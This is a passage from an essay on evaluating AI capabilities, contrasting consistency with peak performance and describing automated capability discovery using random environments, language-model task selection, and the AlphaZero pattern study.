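Preferring a model that performs consistently across tasks makes sense for a company choosing a general assistant. If one model scores 70% on each of four tasks and another scores 100%, 100%, 80% and 0%, both average 70%, but the first is less likely to fail completely when the work changes. The second is better for someone who needs only the first two tasks. Testers still have to decide which tasks to include, so measuring generality doesn't remove the weighting problem. A system like AlphaGo also scores low on generality, however extraordinary its one ability is,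 so the measure is a poor way to find unusual strengths.

### Searching for abilities nobody has listed

Researchers can generate large numbers of new tasks and see what a system does with them, instead of first writing a list of abilities. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) proposes using large AI models for this. It notes that other automated methods produce debate topics, programming challenges or visual puzzles, but that most stay within one domain and so are unlikely to reveal surprising abilities elsewhere.

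The search needs a way to choose which tasks to try. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs to use as environments, which requires no human judgement about what is interesting. But most of these environments would be trivial or meaningless, so a search could run for a very long time without finding anything useful. Recent methods often let a language model judge which tasks are interesting. This is much more efficient, but the model learned what is interesting mostly from human writing. It may combine familiar ideas in ways no person has tried, but it seems less likely to propose a task that depends on something people have never noticed.

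Someone also has to mark the answers, and where software can't check them, human or AI judges may reject good ones that look strange.

Researchers could reduce their reliance on such judges by starting from something the system already does well. The AlphaZero study, for example, looked for patterns that were behind the program's strong moves but rare in human games. Nobody had to name the patterns in advance, and AlphaZero's game results had already shown that it played well. This method is much harder to use where success is less clear than in chess.
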